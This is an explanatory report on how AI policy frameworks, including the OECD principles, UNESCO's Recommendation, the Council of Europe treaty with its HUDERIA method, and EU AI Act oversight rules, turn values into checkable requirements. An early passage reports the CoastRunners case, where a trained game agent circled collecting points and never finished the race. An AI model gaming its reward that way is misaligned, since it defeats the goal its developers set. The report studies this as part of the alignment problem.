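# How global policy frameworks for AI alignment turn shared values into requirements

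## What these frameworks are and how a value becomes a requirement

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems behave according to chosen human intentions or values. Engineers at the companies that build the systems do much of this work, but governments, international bodies and standards committees also contribute by publishing documents on how anyone should build or use AI. These public documents are policy frameworks, and they include principles, treaties, laws, technical standards and practical guidance. Most frameworks start from values, which are things worth protecting or promoting, such as fairness or privacy. A programmer can do very little with the word "fairness" alone, so somebody has to turn it into a requirement, which is a specific thing that a developer or user must do or achieve and that somebody else can check.

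### Two questions inside alignment

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the alignment problem into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to get a system to reliably do what it ought to do. In one of his examples, researchers trained an artificial player to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The player went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race, though nobody disagreed about the goal. The normative part is which values, if any, a system should follow, and people disagree a great deal about that.

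Policy frameworks mostly address the normative part of alignment. For example, a treaty that commits states to protect privacy doesn't include a method for training a model not to reveal private information.

Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers could solve the technical problem now and load in whichever values society settles on later. In reinforcement learning, the training method he has in mind, a system learns by trial and error to make a numerical reward as large as possible. This resembles utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the right action produces the most happiness overall. A right, by contrast, rules out doing certain things to a person however large the total benefit, and Gabriel thinks it may be hard to guarantee respect for rights in a system that learns by maximising. That is a problem for policy frameworks, many of which state their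 values as rights. Gabriel was writing in 2020, though, and developers can now give a chatbot a rule in ordinary language. This makes a right easier to express, but developers still need to test whether the chatbot follows it every time.

Developers also cannot avoid the normative question by letting a system learn values from human behaviour. Gabriel points out that someone still has to decide whose behaviour goes into the data and whether to leave out people who behave badly, and that what people do does not prove what they ought to do. He concludes that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than for the one true morality to encode. Public frameworks are an obvious place to look for such principles, since many come out of negotiation between parties who do not share a morality.

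Alignment researchers have given the normative side less attention. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found normative work comparatively rare and mostly abstract. The finding is limited because the search covered only papers tagged as computer science, up to November 2023, and so missed most of law and political philosophy. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) had identified a more specific gap in most technical discussion, which imagines one person directing one AI agent and leaves out a whole society with conflicting wishes. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) goes further and treats the normative question separately for individuals and families, organisations, nations and the world. Companies build most AI, often mainly for profit, and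 in this view the other levels can push back through laws and international pressure.

### The kinds of framework and their legal force

Frameworks differ most in what happens to someone who ignores them. Principles are short, general statements that AI should respect some value. Governments have agreed on some of them, including the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture agency. These are soft law, which means that states or companies accept commitments but face no legal penalty for breaking them.

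A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and usually affects developers only through the laws those states then pass. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. A law binds developers and users directly, and they can be punished for breaking it. The EU's AI Act is the best-known law written specifically for AI, but older, broader laws also apply. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in AI systems just as it does in paper filing systems.

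Standards are technical documents written by committees of specialists. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, describes how an organisation should set up, run and improve a management system for AI. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but European law presumes that a company following a "harmonised" standard complies with the corresponding law. A voluntary standard can therefore determine, in practice, what a law requires.

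Guidance is practical advice, such as the World Health Organization's 2024 document on large multi-modal models in health care. It is not binding by itself, but a hospital or regulator may adopt it. It is often more detailed than a treaty, so the most binding documents are not necessarily the most precise.

### From value to validation

*AI Value Alignment* (2024), a World Economic Forum white paper, gives a short, concrete account of how a value becomes a requirement. It was written by a council of academics, officials and company researchers for the Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, and it is guidance with no legal force. The process has four steps, starting with a value. A norm, or rule of conduct, interprets the value, and a requirement makes the norm specific enough to build. The last step is validation, a test or audit that shows whether the builder has met the requirement.

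The white paper's main example is a hospital whose AI system supports diagnosis and recommends treatment. For one of the values at stake there, the steps run as follows:

- Value: patient autonomy.
- Norm: respect the patient's choices in the treatment plan.
- Requirement: provide decision-support tools that take in the patient's wishes and give tailored information, with room for cultural preferences such as involving the family.
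- Validation: survey patients' satisfaction, and measure how well the system supports culturally specific ways of deciding.

If a patient prefers a less aggressive treatment because of her personal beliefs, the system should give her that treatment's risks and benefits without pressing her to change her mind. A tester can check for this behavior but can't test software for "autonomy" as such.

The World Economic Forum wants each step documented and open to audit. One method it recommends, the "glass box", turns moral values into verifiable norms for a system's inputs and outputs, which auditors can monitor continuously. According to McKinlay and colleagues, there are now hundreds of AI guidelines, and too many of them describe values in vague language. Developers have to interpret these values themselves, so the same value may be implemented differently in different systems. Software engineers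 have begun to write the steps down more formally. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) offers a notation in which designers record ethical goals alongside functional ones, link the ethical goals to the values behind them, and break the goals into tasks that the system carries out while it runs.

### The values hierarchy

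The same idea appeared earlier in engineering ethics, where it applies to any technology. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) restates the values hierarchy, a scheme van de Poel proposed in 2013. The hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom; testing is a separate phase. Each lower level specifies the one above it, meaning that it states the higher element more precisely for a particular context. It also exists for the sake of that level. For example, the hospital builds a tool for patients' wishes in order to respect their choices, and it respects their choices for the sake of autonomy.

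The requirements for a value cannot be logically deduced from the value itself. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) illustrates this with privacy. The people affected by a system might agree that privacy there means informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased. They might then specify consent as an explicit opt-in, and confidentiality as homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. In another setting, the same norms could be insufficient or irrelevant, so people have to judge whether a norm is an appropriate response to the value and whether it is enough.

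The upward relation is loose. Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four forms of it: the lower element may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or something that removes an obstacle to it. Translating a consent form into the patient's language removes an obstacle to her choosing, but it does not oblige anyone to respect what she chooses. When a standard states only a technical requirement, a reader can also use this relation to recover a value that the committee never wrote down, by asking what the requirement is for.

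People may not agree on what a value means, so a meaning also has to be chosen before the value can be specified. Van de Poel gives the example of a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need a way to decide who sees which data and to change their minds later. If it means sharing information only where appropriate to the context (with one's doctor, say, but not one's employer), the designers have to work out those expectations beforehand and build them in. A framework that requires only "respect for privacy" permits all three designs.

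### Who decides in the hospital

Patient autonomy also means different things in different cultures. The World Economic Forum observes that in some it means giving the patient all the information and leaving the decision to her, while in others relatives commonly take part. It proposes a tool that respects the patient's preferences and allows "input from family members where appropriate".

The last two words leave the hard question unanswered. Suppose a daughter asks to see the system's recommendation before her father does. The hospital should refuse under the individual reading of autonomy, but it might be right to agree under the family reading. The hospital could ask all patients on arrival whom they want to involve. This is close to what van de Poel calls respecification, in which designers look for another adequate version of the values that no longer produces the conflict. Asking is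 probably good design, but it favors the individual reading because the patient decides how much say the family gets.

The choice also affects other values. In the hospital example, privacy means that only authorised staff can see health records, so giving relatives access means rewriting the privacy requirement too. The white paper assigns "human agency" to the doctor, who takes the final decision on the AI's recommendation. The patient, family and doctor all have some claim to decide, and the paper's definitions do not rank their claims. *AI value alignment*, Larsen and Dignum's summary of the white paper, adds that privacy and transparency can conflict, because detailed explanations build trust but can raise privacy concerns. It suggests combining transparent algorithms with encryption. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the records, but it does not determine how much an explanation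 should reveal to its reader.

Even the validation step involves a choice. A patient may be satisfied with a decision that his relatives made for him, so a good score on a satisfaction survey is consistent with both readings of autonomy.

Van de Poel distinguishes four kinds of disagreement about a value: whether it is relevant, how much it matters relative to other values, what it means, and how to specify it in the case at hand. The disagreement over the family is about what autonomy means, so more technical detail will not resolve it. He sees some hope in deliberation, since people can agree on requirements while still disagreeing about the underlying values. Negotiation is riskier, because a compromise may only reflect what the most powerful parties would accept.

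### Where the values come from

The World Economic Forum lists five sources from which a developer might take values in the first place:

- International instruments, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and, for autonomous weapons, the Geneva Conventions.
- Ethical principles and moral philosophy, which differ between Western, Eastern and African traditions.
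- National laws, for example Thailand's ban on insulting the monarch and Singapore's 2019 act against online falsehoods.
- Social norms and common practices, including etiquette.
- Human preferences in each area of application, which developers learn from user studies. People want a health assistant to be empathetic, for instance, and to use plain words.

These sources differ in kind and can conflict. The white paper ranks social norms below both universal values and national law, but it has no rule for conflicts between those two. For example, the Universal Declaration protects freedom of expression, but a chatbot in Thailand must not insult the king. Whether a chatbot that follows the Thai rule is "aligned" depends on which source takes priority.

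The white paper also objects that guidelines tend to blend human values, such as justice, privacy and agency, with measures of how well a system operates, such as robustness, transparency and explainability. The difference matters because a diagnostic tool can be robust, giving accurate answers day after day, and still take no account of what the patient wants. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, by Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023), made much the same objection a year earlier. In their view, governments and non-profit bodies tend to write broad values without clear definitions, while academic and industry groups tend to write down technical problems they already know how to study.

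The distinction is sound, but people draw it in different places. The World Economic Forum itself lists transparency among the "core values" later in the same introduction. Yi and colleagues treat human control as an applied principle, one level below the values. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) takes its top-level values from an EU expert group: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It treats seven narrower principles, including privacy protection, as norms. The values hierarchy suggests a test, which is to ask whether people want something for its own sake or for what it helps them achieve. In the hospital, people want transparency mostly so that the patient can choose and the auditor can check, which makes it a norm.

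The early frameworks were nearly all voluntary. The engineers' association IEEE issued a first version of its *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016, and the Asilomar AI Principles and the Montreal Declaration followed in 2017. The EU expert group's ethics guidelines, a set of Chinese governance principles and the OECD's principles came out in 2019. By 2023 Yi and colleagues put the number of guidance documents at over 80. Firmer instruments followed: ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, the Council of Europe's treaty in May 2024 and the EU AI Act, which entered into force that August. The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

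## Common principles agreed by governments

Many governments have signed the same lists of principles for AI, even though they do not share a religion or a moral philosophy. The two main examples are the OECD's AI Principles of 2019 and UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021. Supporters of this approach think governments should agree on general principles and let each country work out the details under its own laws.

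### Agreement without a shared morality

Much of the philosophical case for common principles comes from John Rawls, who asked how citizens with incompatible beliefs could live under the same political rules. His answer was an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principles for their own reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he wants the state to leave him alone. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win. People in an overlapping consensus have moral reasons for their principles, so they should keep to them even when the balance of power shifts.

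Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles for AI alignment. The first is to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all support. The second is to ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and the third is to combine people's views through a fair procedure. He sees human rights as a promising basis for a global consensus, because thinkers have defended them from within Western, Islamic, African and Confucian traditions.

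People often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorised agreement". For example, two people may both want to protect an endangered species, one for its own sake and the other because it might yield a medicine. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied this idea to AI policy. They were concerned about a split between researchers who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who work on long-term risks from far more capable systems. They argued that the two groups could support the same policies without first settling whose problem matters more.

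Stix and Maas were writing about researchers, but their reasoning also applies to governments. The preamble to the OECD's principles appeals both to human rights and to making trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". A government that cares mainly about exports can therefore sign the same text as one that cares mainly about rights.

### How the OECD wrote and revised its principles

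The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. Its digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group, according to the drafting history in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their work into a draft Recommendation, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first signatories were the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's.

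There are five values-based principles:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities.
- **The rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.** Those who build or run AI should respect these throughout a system's life and keep a capacity for human oversight.
- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with AI and get the information they need to understand and challenge its outputs.
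- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions.
- **Accountability.** Those who build or run AI should answer for how it works, keep traceable records and manage its risks.

Five further recommendations cover what governments should do, such as fund research and prepare workers for change. The World Economic Forum's complaint that guidelines mix human values with performance measures also applies here, since the principles put robustness on the same level as human rights.

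An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to carry it out. The wording also gives them wide discretion, because under the second, third and fifth principles, measures should be appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. A government can therefore demand more of a tool that helps judges set sentences than of one that recommends films.

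The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces "content", and that a system's objectives may be implicit. In May 2024 ministers revised the principles themselves, for reasons the OECD (2024) gave in a report on the first five years. Generative AI had made convincing fakes easier to produce, so the second principle now covers misinformation and disinformation, with a proviso about freedom of expression. Governments had also begun to discuss the risk of humans losing control of AI, notably at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Under the revised fourth principle, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Ministers also added privacy to the heading of the second principle and environmental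 sustainability to the first principle. They moved traceability and risk management from safety to accountability because both apply to every principle.

When the OECD revised its principles, it kept the original five and added none. Most of the changes were more specific duties under the existing headings. Supporters of general principles would predict this, although a list can also last because it rules out very little.

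By December 2023 the OECD principles had 46 adherents: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The European Commission then announced that the EU would adhere, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) counts it among ten adherents from outside the OECD, which would make 48. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives 47. The sources may have counted at different dates, or only one of them may have included the EU.

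Governments have a practical reason to adhere to the OECD's principles. According to *About OECD.AI*, they must do so before joining the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body now merged with the OECD's AI work. China, India and Russia were not on the 2023 list of adherents, so the principles are weaker evidence of agreement between moral traditions than the G20's welcome might suggest.

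### Transparency, from the principle to the company

Under the current third principle, those who build or run AI should provide "meaningful information" so that people understand in general what a system can and cannot do, and know when they are interacting with one, including at work. The information should also enable those affected by an output to understand it and those harmed by it to challenge it.

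The 2024 revision made this principle more detailed but not stricter throughout. It added the sources of a system's data to the information people should get, but it also added the condition "where feasible and useful". Under the 2019 text, people challenging a decision should get plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The revision moved the reference to plain information to the clause on understanding an output, and the clause on challenges now mentions only information that enables a challenge.

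The OECD (2026) gives much more detail in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, dated 19 February 2026 in Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means looking for harm that a business might cause or be connected with, dealing with it, and reporting on what was done. The guidance supports both the AI Principles and the OECD's older guidelines for multinational companies. It has six steps: adopt policies, identify risks, prevent or reduce harm, track the results, communicate them, and help put right any harm done. It is meant for companies that supply data, money or computing power, companies that develop and operate AI, and companies that only use it.

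Suppose a company sells the diagnostic system from the hospital example. To follow the guidance on transparency, it would do roughly this:

- Adopt a policy that commits it to the OECD principles, and make senior managers responsible for due diligence.
- Record where its data came from and how it processed them. Keep the complete code, with instructions that would let someone reproduce the outputs, and document the model's limitations and biases.
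- Tell people that it is using AI. Explain outputs by giving the type and source of the input data, the main steps in processing them, and the criteria for the decision.
- Give a clear explanation, at the level of an average user, when an automated decision may significantly affect somebody.
- Publish the system's capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses, along with the significant risks found and the action taken.

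An auditor could check most of these items, which are much more specific than "meaningful information". But the guidance sets almost no minimum standards. Each company sets its own risk thresholds and should document the items above "where relevant and feasible". Unless the law requires it, the company need not disclose its source code or proprietary datasets. The OECD also accepts that making a system explainable may reduce its accuracy and put small firms at a disadvantage, and it describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". Two companies could both follow the guidance and give the same patient explanations of very different depth.

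The guidance is more demanding about a company's suppliers. In one example, a company develops a system to detect skin cancer and buys its training images from another firm. That firm's workers label graphic images without mental health support, and many report harm. The developer is "directly linked" to the harm, though it did not cause it. If it keeps buying the images and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm. These expectations come from the guidelines for multinationals and do not appear in the text of the transparency principle. Under the guidelines, people can also bring complaints through offices called National Contact Points.

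OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, lobbied for a stronger text and found the result disappointing. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch calls the guidance a useful resource but objects that it fails to identify the many human and environmental risks of AI. The OECD deliberately left the list of risks open so that the guidance would not go out of date. That is a reasonable aim, but it lets each company decide which risks to look for, and a company may have commercial reasons not to search thoroughly.

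### UNESCO's Recommendation and its two assessments

UNESCO's Recommendation is better evidence of agreement across moral traditions. All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, including China, India, Russia, Iran and almost every country in Africa. The United States was not a member at the time.

The Recommendation begins with four values: human rights and human dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The last value rests on the idea that each person belongs to a larger whole, an idea with no close counterpart in the OECD's list. Of the ten principles that follow, several resemble the OECD's, including transparency, fairness, safety and accountability. Others, such as proportionality and public awareness of AI, do not have their own headings in the OECD's list. The Recommendation then applies its values and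 principles to eleven policy areas, including data, education, health, gender, culture and work.

Most of UNESCO's text is as general as the OECD's, and in both the level of transparency depends on the context. A few passages are much more specific. States agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that humans should not hand over life-and-death decisions to it. UNESCO has no power to punish a state that violates these limits.

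UNESCO published two tools in 2023 to help put the text into practice. One of them, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, assesses a whole country. A national team answers questions about the country's laws, society, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. The questions include whether the country has a data protection law and how many people can get online. The result is a report with recommendations for the government, and UNESCO does not use it to rank countries. Dozens of governments have begun an assessment, though fewer have finished one. Chile was among the first to finish, and it revised its national AI policy in 2024.

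The Ethical Impact Assessment covers a single system and is aimed mainly at public bodies that buy AI. The project team first considers the project's purpose and whether a method without AI could achieve it. The team then works through the principles one at a time, looking at what could go wrong, who might suffer and what safeguards exist. A public hospital buying the diagnostic system would have to explain why it needs AI at all, which the seller's transparency report would be unlikely to cover. But as with the OECD's guidance, the team has to judge for itself whether its answers are good enough.

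The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again, effective 31 December 2026. The Recommendation created no legal duties, so leaving will not release the country from any, but UNESCO will have less influence over the government of the country where many of the largest AI developers are based. The State Department objected mainly to UNESCO's wider social agenda and its admission of Palestine, and the United States still adheres to the OECD's principles, so leaving does not imply that it rejects the Recommendation's values.

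### Whether agreement on general words is empty

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that governments have agreed on very little. Perhaps China and France can both endorse privacy only because the word does not commit either to a particular law.

The argument that Stix and Maas borrowed from Sunstein supports the OECD and UNESCO lists less than it first seems to. Sunstein most valued incompletely theorised agreements about particular cases. In his example, two people agree on what to do about a species and differ only on their reasons. When people agree on a general principle but not on what follows from it, Sunstein called the agreement "incompletely specified", which better describes most of the OECD and UNESCO texts. His argument fits UNESCO's passage on social scoring much better than it fits "fairness".

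Rawls's theory has a related problem. A signature does not show whether a government accepts a principle for moral reasons or because refusing would be embarrassing. An overlapping consensus and a truce can produce the same document, and the difference appears only when governments have to give something up to keep the principle.

Still, general words can exclude things. In van de Poel's health app example, "respect for privacy" was compatible with three different designs, but not with selling patients' records to anyone who asked. Governments have also agreed on some exact wording. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty both use the OECD's updated definition of an AI system, so lawmakers have a common starting point for deciding which products a rule covers, even if they disagree about what the rule should be.

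Supporters would add that the differences between countries are intended. The OECD's 2024 report lists many national versions of transparency. Helsinki and Amsterdam keep public registers of the algorithms they use. In Norway, public bodies must give reasons for decisions about individuals, which supports the right to appeal. Spain requires transparency about AI systems that influence working conditions. These rules inform different people about different things, and each is more useful to the people it informs than a compromise every government could have accepted.

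It is harder to tell whether the shared principles led to any of these rules, and the OECD's figures may not settle this. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 of the 46 adherents had one by January 2024, and three more were writing one. The OECD's database then held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The OECD's *AI principles* page says that initiatives in this database "follow" the principles.

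However, the figures are weak evidence of influence, because national officials report their own countries' initiatives and many governments would have written an AI strategy in those years anyway. The report's examples of transparency include a 2016 French law that predates the principles by three years and a Canadian AI bill that lapsed in January 2025. The report's evidence of direct borrowing is more persuasive. The United Kingdom's and Israel's principles reflect the OECD's, and Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their national strategies draw on the OECD principles.

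The OECD also found that governments had mostly used non-binding guidelines to carry out the principle on human rights and fairness. One exception it reports is the Netherlands, where public authorities must now complete a fundamental rights assessment for the algorithms they use. The Dutch authorities created this duty, which is much firmer than anything in the OECD's text. The OECD found that few governments had set up ways to monitor and evaluate their AI strategies, and it calls transparency "complex" to put into practice despite broad agreement that it matters.

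## Human rights and binding law

Some lawyers think governments never needed new ethical principles for AI. Human rights treaties already protect privacy, equality and freedom of expression, and every UN member state has ratified at least one of the main treaties. These lawyers argue that AI policy should apply human rights law because it has definitions, courts and remedies, which the OECD's and UNESCO's lists of principles lack.

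### The case for starting from rights

People often disagree about what counts as algorithmic harm. *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability* (McGregor, Murray and Ng, 2019) argues that human rights law provides a definition that states have already accepted. *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna, 2020) objects to voluntary ethics codes because companies can choose their own values and nobody enforces the codes. It calls for developers to build human rights protections into their systems from the design stage, supervised by outside authorities with legal powers.

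A Dutch case shows that a court can apply existing human rights law to a government data system without a law about AI. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined personal data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. One of the court's reasons was that nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

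They asked whether the interference with private life had a basis in law, served a legitimate aim, and was necessary and proportionate. A judge can use these established questions to examine whichever of van de Poel's three designs for a private health app the developer picks, and has the power to stop it, but the questions would not determine which design to pick.

Human rights law has gaps. Its treaties mainly bind states, but companies build most AI. Courts also tend to act late. The law behind SyRI had been in force for six years when the judges ruled. The Council of Europe's AI treaty partly addresses both problems.

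### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The United States, Japan, Mexico and other countries outside Europe helped negotiate it. In the explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) presents the treaty, which creates no new human rights, as a way to make states apply their existing obligations to AI.

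A state that joins takes on duties of several kinds:

- Put seven principles into effect: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation.
- Make sure that people can get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed, and that they can complain to an authority.
- Have measures for identifying, assessing and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including tests before first use where appropriate.
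- Give one or more independent bodies the powers and resources to check compliance.
- Report to the other parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

The wording gives states wide discretion. Most duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state may be able to rely on laws it already has. Under the explanatory report, states can also carry out the treaty through administrative measures and non-binding guidance. Some duties are weaker. For example, a state need only "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

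The treaty also does not set up a court. If two states disagree about what it means, they are supposed to negotiate. People in the Council of Europe's member states, but not those in Canada or Japan, can still take their government to the European Court of Human Rights if the complaint concerns a right in the older human rights convention.

The treaty has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It also exempts research on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could therefore train a very capable model without coming under the treaty until it released the model or tested it in a way that risked such interference.

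States must apply the treaty in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state can either apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations, and Ukraine has chosen other measures, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act. A company's duties therefore depend largely on what the state where it operates has declared, which seriously limits a treaty about a technology that companies mostly control.

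The treaty is the first binding one on AI, but it is not yet in force. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories but only one ratification, from the EU. The EU deposited its ratification on 15 May 2026 after the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of at least three months, so it cannot enter into force before 2027. The Council of Europe counts all G7 members among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified.

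### HUDERIA, step by step

The treaty requires states to have measures for assessing risk but does not prescribe a method. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as HUDERIA, offers one that both governments and companies can use. It grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

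Suppose a city wants an AI system to choose which benefit claims its officials should investigate. A team following HUDERIA would work through four elements:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team writes down the system's purpose, its data, the people it could affect and how far humans take part in its decisions. It looks for risk factors in the setting (such as past discrimination against some claimants), in the design (such as unrepresentative data) and in the planned use (such as untrained staff). It then lists the possible harms and gives each a first rating for scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scale means how serious the harm is, and scope covers how many people it reaches and for how long. The team finishes with a triage. It can abandon the system, end the assessment because the risks are slight, or go on.
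2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team works out which groups have most at stake and considers what its own background may lead it to overlook. It sets aims for the consultation, picks a method that suits the people concerned, and carries it out. Claimants without internet access, for example, could not answer an online survey.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team examines how each harm could come about, looks for harms it missed, and rates all of them again on the same four variables. A wrongly stopped payment may be easy to reverse for someone with savings but not for someone who loses her home.
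4. **Mitigation plan.** The team chooses measures in a fixed order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, or compensate them. The city might drop a data source that singles out one neighbourhood, and require an official to examine every flagged claim. The plan also names who is responsible and, where appropriate, explains how claimants can seek a remedy.

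The team then repeats the assessment as conditions change, such as when the city retrains the model or benefit rules change. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* gives the similar example of a recruitment system that proves biased, where the plan might be to adjust the algorithm or add human controls.

During the triage the team also answers HUDERIA's "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all. These include whether the system suits the problem, whether an existing process would do better, and whether the city has the staff and money to manage the risks. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment starts with much the same questions.

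The zero questions help the team decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks, which is an odd test for a rights-based method, since rights are meant to hold whatever the benefits. HUDERIA includes a separate question about whether the use is incompatible with human rights, so a team can still reject a system that would save the city a lot of money. But a team that treats everything as one calculation would be treating rights much like interests.

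HUDERIA also leaves the result largely to the people doing the assessment. It has no formula for combining the four ratings and sets no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Teams may change the order of the elements or use only some of them, and consulting the people affected is optional. Two cities could follow the method carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same software. The document has no legal force, and the Council of Europe does not intend it to help interpret the treaty.

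More detailed material is arriving slowly. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) reports that a set of supporting tools for the methodology was promised for 2025, and that member states' government representatives took note of the first part, on context-based risk analysis, in February 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* describes a meeting where participants discussed further parts and an online tool.

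### Human agency in the EU system

In *Pluralism in AI Governance*, Wa Nkongolo (2026) calls effective regulation a "value translation layer" because it converts democratic principles into concrete requirements. The EU has taken this process further than the Council of Europe. It has developed human agency from an ethical principle into a checklist, then a law, and then a technical standard.

In 2018, the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) derives four principles from the fundamental rights in EU law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Respect for autonomy means that people who interact with AI should keep full control over their own decisions, and that AI should not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate them.

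The group then turned the principles into seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- safe and technically reliable systems
- respect for privacy and proper management of data
- transparency
- fair treatment of a diverse public, without discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

The first requirement treats agency and oversight separately. Agency means that users should be able to make informed choices and challenge the system. The person responsible for oversight might approve each decision, monitor the system as it runs, or decide whether and when to use it.

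In July 2020 the same group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary checklist for developers and users. Its questions include whether people could mistake the system's output for a human decision, whether they might rely on the system too much, whether its supervisors have been trained, and whether there is a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. Organisations use ALTAI to assess themselves, and it has no pass mark.

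Article 14 of the AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. If the diagnostic system from the hospital example counts as high-risk, the doctor who supervises it must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves strangely
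- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The hospital has its own duty to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

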